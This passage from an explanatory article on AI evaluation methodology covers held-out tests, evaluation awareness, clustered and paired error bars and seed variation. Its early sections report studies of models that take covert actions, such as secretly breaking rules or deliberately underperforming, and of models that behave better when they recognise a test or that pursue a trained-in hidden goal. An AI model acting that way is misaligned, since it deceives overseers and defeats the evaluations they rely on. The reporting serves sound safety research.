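When an agent gets a harmful request, doing nothing has the same effect as refusing. Command R made unsafe calls on 11% of harmful requests, the lowest rate among the five models with ordinary tool prompts. But every tool call it made on harmful requests was unsafe, and it made no calls on the other 89%. It also used tools on only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

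### Training against scheming

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published one of the broadest held-out tests, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. Scheming means secretly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. As a broader proxy for scheming, the researchers measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. Deliberative alignment trains a model to reason from written principles before it acts, and in this study the principles opposed covert action and deception.

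The held-out tests were 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, chosen to be very different from the training data. After safety training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. In a harder test, the researchers trained a hidden goal into a model before the safety training. The safety training largely stopped the model from pursuing that goal, but further probing still found misbehaviour.

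The researchers stress that covert actions became rare but did not disappear. Their methods relied on reading the models' reasoning, which may not remain possible. They did not test a model that was already deceiving its trainers, the case that worries many safety researchers most. They also could not rule out that the models behaved better partly because they recognised the tests.

### When every scenario looks like a test

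Evaluation awareness, or recognising a test, acts as shared structure, much as the Reuters style did in the fake-news data. If every training and held-out scenario contains a suspiciously convenient temptation, a model could learn to behave well whenever it meets one. New scenarios, tools and goals would not reveal this, because the temptation would still signal a test.

Many models can recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from evaluations or real use, and the AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Some of this performance may reflect accidental differences between the two sets of transcripts. Which model wrote a transcript should have been irrelevant, but it explained 11% of the variation in scores for real use. A model that can recognise a test will not necessarily change its behaviour, and if it does, it may behave better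 or worse. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave worse if it realises that its actions have no real consequences.

Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore varied the models' awareness of being tested by intervening on the frequent mentions of it in their written reasoning. Covert actions became less common with this awareness and more common without it. This is evidence that awareness affects behaviour, but not that it produced the whole drop from 13% to 0.4%. Comparing the models before and after training, with awareness suppressed in both, would give a better estimate of what training changed.

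A simpler method is to tell the model that it is in a test. *Value Leakage* (2026) added a sentence saying so to prompts that measured how far a model's own values bias its answers. The models mentioned the evaluation more often and showed much less bias. But the sentence described the prompt as "designed to test your behavior", so it may also have worked as a hint to behave well.

Safety training could change how well a model recognises tests. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), fine-tuning models to be more sycophantic, or eager to please, raised their evaluation awareness. Testers should therefore measure awareness before and after training. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting mentions is not enough. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) distinguished evaluation prompts from deployment prompts by their internal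 activations in all six models it examined.

Sixteen of the 53 evaluations in the OpenAI study drew on real user traffic, and the new model did better on 14 of them. The average gain on those 16 was 3.6 points, compared with an implied average of about 11.5 points on the other 37. Awareness of being tested could explain this difference, but the model may also have had less room to improve if it already handled most real requests well. The 3.6-point gain is the better guide to what users would notice.

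### Held-out tests for ten kinds of misbehaviour

Chen and colleagues had AI agents invent training methods to counter ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each problem, the agents tried to raise a model's scores on three to five benchmarks. The researchers kept one more benchmark hidden from the agents and used it to choose among the leading methods. They then tested the chosen method with Petri, a tool in which one AI system invents scenarios and holds conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour.

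For each of the ten problems, the method with the best visible scores beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The chosen methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and nearly always reduced misbehaviour in the Petri conversations. The size of the improvement varied. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, the score for obeying hidden instructions fell from 8.7 to 2.1, but deception fell only from 7.5 to 5.7.

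Using several benchmarks was essential. When the agents worked with only one benchmark for hidden instructions, their best method closed 71% of the gap to a perfect score on that benchmark. Of two other benchmarks, it closed the gap by 2% on one and widened it by 12% on the other. Similarly, methods developed on one benchmark for jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers, brought almost no average improvement on the rest.

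Some hidden benchmarks differed from the visible ones more than others. For hidden instructions, the change was large, from text tasks to an agent using tools. For power seeking, the change was much smaller, because the hidden benchmark consisted of unseen games from a collection that the agents had already used. The headline results also don't show that scores for following instructions fell for all ten chosen methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The check on general ability was too imprecise to rule out drops of that size.

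### What a developer can claim

Results like these support claims about a specific behaviour in a specific range of situations, relative to a specific comparison. Apollo Research and OpenAI can claim that, after training, o3 took covert actions much less often across 26 kinds of evaluation unlike the training data, but not that it no longer schemes. Kutasov and colleagues similarly describe Claude Opus 4.5's 0% rate on the honeypots as a result on their current tests and no guarantee of safety elsewhere. Chen and colleagues' paper has a more precise title than Anthropic's earlier blog post, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures.

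This standard is too strict, because no set of tests can cover every situation, and repeated success in very different settings is still evidence of a general change. The 53 evaluations in the OpenAI study came from many researchers and used different formats and grading methods, so a quirk of one test can't explain the 44 improvements.

But repeating similar tests does little to rule out an explanation that applies to all of them. If the model could recognise all 53 evaluations as tests, a 54th of the same kind would provide almost no evidence about how it behaves when it believes the situation is real. A new evaluation adds more when it lacks something the earlier ones shared. Examples include testing on real user traffic after a series of artificial scenarios, or on tool use after a series of conversations.

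## Error bars, several test sets and what to report

Researchers often treat a good score on one OOD test set as a sign that a model will do well under other shifts. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) checked this for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They fine-tuned two families of open language models, OPT (2022) and OLMo2 (2024), on a few examples from one dataset, then tested them on that dataset and seven others. They removed items labelled "neutral", so guessing scores 50% on every test.

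The table gives the accuracy of the largest model in each family after training on 128 examples from SNLI, averaged over three runs.

| Test set | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-distribution) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| RTE | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| ANLI | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| WNLI | 52.0% | 73.9% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

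A tester who used only MNLI, which covers ten genres of speech and writing, would conclude that OPT generalises well, but one who used only PAWS, whose sentence pairs come from scrambling words, would conclude that OPT does no better than guessing. The choice of test set also changes which model looks better. OPT leads OLMo2 by 16 points on SciTail, which comes from science exams, but trails it by 20 on PAWS.

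### Do scores on different test sets rise together?

A single test set could still be a useful guide if models that did better than expected on one OOD test also did so on others. Simply correlating the scores would exaggerate this, because a model that gets better at the task in general tends to improve on every test. Boglioni and colleagues therefore removed the effect of in-distribution accuracy. They measured all eight accuracies at many points during training and, for each OOD test set d, fitted a curve f that predicts OOD accuracy from in-distribution accuracy. The residual at point t is the difference between the actual and the predicted accuracy:

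e(d, t) = OOD accuracy(d, t) − f(in-distribution accuracy(t))

If a model with 90% on SNLI would normally get 60% on HANS but gets 65%, its residual on HANS is +5 points. The partial correlation between two test sets is the ordinary correlation between their residuals:

ρ(d₁, d₂) = corr(e(d₁), e(d₂))

A partial correlation near 1 would mean that a model that does unexpectedly well on one test also does unexpectedly well on the other. Boglioni and colleagues found no stable pattern. The same two test sets could have a strong positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and neither larger models nor a different training dataset made the results more consistent.

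Some of this inconsistency may be noise. Each correlation comes from only three training runs, and neighbouring points within a run are similar, so strong correlations can arise by chance. The study also covers only one task and fairly old models, and its checks for contamination were mostly inconclusive. But the large differences in the accuracy table don't depend on the correlations, and they are enough to show that a single OOD score can mislead.

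### Do tests of the same ability agree?

The eight inference datasets test different weaknesses, so some difference in their results is natural. More surprisingly, results also differ between tests designed for the same ability. Sun and colleagues trained six kinds of model on 18 splits of four datasets, including SCAN and COGS, and compared how the models ranked on each split. Most of the splits were meant to test compositional generalisation, the ability to recombine familiar parts.

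Agreement between splits was measured with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two splits rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average was 0.22, so two splits agreed on about 61% of model pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Retraining the models with different random seeds and comparing a split with itself gave 0.76, or about 88% agreement. Only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits reached 0.7.

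Even when Sun and colleagues used the same kind of split on all four datasets, holding out longer examples, the average agreement was only 0.16. The pretrained model T5 got 83% on COGS's gaps, against 21% for a one-directional LSTM, yet the LSTM was slightly ahead on SCAN's length split. Different splits of the same dataset agreed somewhat more (0.38) than the same kind of split on different datasets (0.32). Datasets written by people agreed most, at 0.54.

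Six models form only 15 pairs, so any single τ is imprecise. The average of the 153 τ values is more reliable, and it suggests that a claim about compositional generalisation needs test sets from several sources as well as several kinds of split.

### Questions that come in groups

Each of these scores also needs an error bar. The usual formula for the standard error of an accuracy p on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 60% accuracy on 500 questions, this gives a standard error of 2.2 points and a 95% confidence interval of about ±4 points.

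The formula assumes that the questions are independent. Suppose instead that the 500 questions come from 20 templates, with 25 questions each. A model that gets one question from a template right will probably get others from it right, so each extra question adds less information. The design effect measures how much this inflates the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of questions per template and ρ is the correlation between scores on questions from the same template. If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.3 = 8.2. The 500 questions then give about as much information as 500/8.2 = 61 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 2.2 to 6.3 points.

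Writing more questions from the same templates hardly helps. Even an unlimited number from these 20 templates would be worth only 20/0.3 ≈ 67 independent questions. If the 500 questions came from 100 templates with five questions each, they would be worth about 227.

For groups of unequal size, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that needs no separate estimate of ρ:

clustered standard error = (1/n) √ Σ_c (Σ_i (s_ic − s̄))²

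The inner sum adds the differences between each score s_ic in group c and the overall average s̄. If the answers to a group's questions tend to be right or wrong together, these differences accumulate instead of cancelling.

Miller applied the formula to Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the questions gave only about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones. On MGSM, which translates each of 250 mathematics problems into ten languages, the ratio was 1.88. That implies a ρ of about 0.28, close to the 0.3 assumed above. On RACE-H the ratio was 1.10, so the effect has to be measured for each benchmark.

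Clustering by template is right for claims about new templates in general, because another tester would have written different ones. With only 20 groups, the formula tends to make the standard error slightly too small, so using a multiplier of 2.09 instead of the usual 1.96 for a 95% interval helps.

A judge model adds uncertainty, because another judge or another wording of its instructions would give different scores. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that ordinary standard errors in two applications were 53–70% smaller than ones that included these choices. Adding test items narrows the interval around a score but doesn't reduce this error, so the score may still be wrong. Testers also need to vary the judge and its instructions. When an evaluation has several sources of variation, a single statistical model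 can estimate each of them. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend this approach in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

### Comparing the model and the null on the same questions

The model's lead over the strongest null also needs an interval. Checking whether the two scores' intervals overlap wastes information. If the model and the null answered the same questions, a hard set of questions probably lowered both scores, and much of that effect cancels in the difference.

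A paired comparison subtracts the null's score from the model's on every question and calculates the standard error of those differences. When answers are simply right or wrong, only the questions on which the two disagree matter. If g and l are the shares of questions that only the model and only the null get right, then, for n independent questions,

standard error of the lead = √((g + l − (g − l)²) / n)

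Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, illustrates the benefit of pairing with HumanEval's 164 programming problems. For two typical language models that solve about half of the problems, an unpaired comparison can detect a difference of about 11 points, and a paired one can detect about 8. Combining pairing with averaging over many answers to each problem lowers this to between 2 and 4 points. Averaging removes the randomness in a model's answers, but the result still depends on which problems the benchmark contains.

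Pairing helps less when the two programs tend to miss different questions, as a language model and a word-count null may. In the earlier tie between GPT-4.1 and such a null, both answered the same question correctly less often than expected by chance, so the paired standard error (5.9 points), which is still the correct one, is slightly larger than the unpaired one (5.5).

For statistics with no simple formula, such as the skill score, the tester can resample by group:

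1. Draw 20 templates at random from the 20 in the test, allowing repeats, and take all the questions from each.
2. Recalculate the model's score, the null's score and the skill score on this new set.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Drawing single questions instead would break up the groups and make the interval too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) applies the same rule to paraphrases by resampling each question together with all its rewordings. It also tests its procedure on two samples of answers from the same model, where there is no real difference. If such a test produces significant differences much more than 5% of the time, the error bars are too narrow.

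### Variation between training runs

Two models trained in the same way on the same data can generalise very differently. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the examples and the starting values of the final layer. In-distribution accuracy was always between 83.6% and 84.8%. But on sentence pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where chance is 50%.

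Results from different seeds can also fall into two groups. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small Transformers on additions of up to 35 digits, with hundreds of random seeds, and tested them on 40 digits. At many model sizes, some runs generalised well and others failed, with few in between. If half the runs get 90% and half get 10%, the average of 50% describes none of them, so it is better to report every run or the share that succeeded.

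Larger models' scores also vary with the seed. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a language model to reason in Greek, and three runs that differed only in their seed scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This 7.7-point range was larger than the effect of any change they had made to the data or the training method. They calculate that detecting even the largest of these effects, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs of each version, which was more than they could run. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the variation, but it was enough to overturn conclusions from weeks of their work.

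Wang objects to using variation between seeds as the general standard for significance, because one seed can produce a model that really is worse than another. Whether that variation matters depends on the claim. A company testing a model it is about to release needs to know only how that model performs, so the uncertainty from the questions is enough. A researcher who claims that a training method or an architecture improves generalisation has to show that the improvement holds when the model is retrained with different seeds.

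### Deciding before seeing the results

All these intervals are valid only if the tester did not choose the analysis because of its result. Someone who tries five splits and three nulls has 15 possible comparisons, and the most favourable one is probably partly due to luck. Testers can prevent this by fixing the split, the nulls and the metric in advance. They can still run other analyses later if they report that these were not planned.

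Using several test sets raises the chance of a false positive. With eight independent tests and a 5% false-positive rate on each, a model with no real lead would appear to beat the null on at least one test about 34% of the time. A claim that the model beats the null "on some test sets" therefore needs a stricter threshold for each test, such as 0.05/8. A claim that it beats the null on all eight needs no correction, because one failure is enough to reject it. Rankings need the same care. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compares six models on 1,497 questions, pairs the results by question, and corrects for the number of comparisons before claiming that one model is better than another.

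It also helps to decide in advance how large a lead would matter. Kirouane and Petrocheilos set a target before using reinforcement learning to train a model to follow the instruction "think in English". Compliance rose by 9.1 points, which they report as a real improvement that fell short of the target. Without the target, the result could easily have been called a success. A claim that two scores are practically the same also needs a limit on how large a difference is negligible, because a wide interval that includes zero may also include large differences.

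### An invented evaluation from claim to verdict

Suppose a company has fine-tuned a model to turn its sales staff's questions into database queries. It wants to claim that the model can handle question templates that were not in the fine-tuning data, and does so better than a program that copies old queries.

Before fine-tuning, the testers hold out every question from 22 templates. They then search for similar wording and find that two of these are paraphrases of training templates. They drop both, leaving 20 templates with 25 questions each. The compound divergence from the training data is 0.4, which confirms that many combinations are new. For a second test, they collect 300 questions from 30 templates used in another department, which has its own database.

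The testers try three nulls on separate development data and keep the strongest, which finds the most similar training question, copies its query and inserts the new names. The model and the null each get one attempt per question. Two database specialists agree on 90% of the queries for the new templates, so the testers use 90% as the ceiling. They also decide that the model must lead the null by at least 10 points to be worth its cost.

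| | Familiar templates | New templates | Other department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 88% | 60% | 41% |
| Copying null | 71% | 48% | 38% |
| In-distribution control | | 80% | |

The model's accuracy falls by 28 points, from about 88% on familiar templates to about 60% on new ones. The control, which trained on other questions from the new templates, gets 80% on the same new-template test, so about 8 of those points come from harder questions and 20 from the shift in templates.

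On the new templates, the model leads the null by 12 points. The model alone is right on 22% of the questions and the null alone on 10%. The interval for the lead depends greatly on how the testers calculate it:

| Method | 95% interval for the 12-point lead |
|---|---|
| Paired, but treating all 500 questions as independent | 7 to 17 points |
| Clustered by template, but unpaired (ρ = 0.3 for both programs) | −7 to 31 points |
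| Clustered and paired | 3 to 21 points |

For the last row, the testers calculate the lead separately on each template. These 20 leads have a standard deviation of 20 points, so the standard error is 20/√20 = 4.5, and the margin is 2.09 × 4.5, or about 9 points. The margin would be much too small if the testers ignored the templates. If they ignored the pairing, it would be too wide for them to detect the lead.

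The skill score is (60 − 48)/(90 − 48) = 0.29. Dividing the ends of the interval by the same 42 points gives a rough range of 0.06 to 0.51. Resampling whole templates would give a better range, because the null's score is uncertain too.

In the other department, the model leads by 3 points. Its leads on the 30 templates have a standard deviation of 24 points, so the interval runs from −6 to 12. The model may have no advantage there or one large enough to matter.

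The company can claim that its model handles new templates for the sales database better than copying does. It can't claim that the lead reaches the 10 points it required, since the interval includes much smaller values, or that the model works for other departments. It also can't claim that its training method reliably produces such models, because it trained only one. To narrow the interval to about 5 points either side, it would need roughly (2 × 20/5)² = 64 templates of the same size. Adding more questions to the existing 20 would help much less.

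### What to report

A reader can check a claim about generalisation if the report includes:

- the claim, including whether it concerns one trained model or a training method
- what the testers held out, and when they fixed the split
- the measured distance between the training and test data
- the checks for leakage, what they found and what the testers removed
- every null they tried, with its score and the number of attempts that it and the model had
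- the score of the in-distribution control on the same test items
- the interval for the lead over the strongest null, with the number of items, groups and training runs
- the model version, the harness, any judge model and the date of the test
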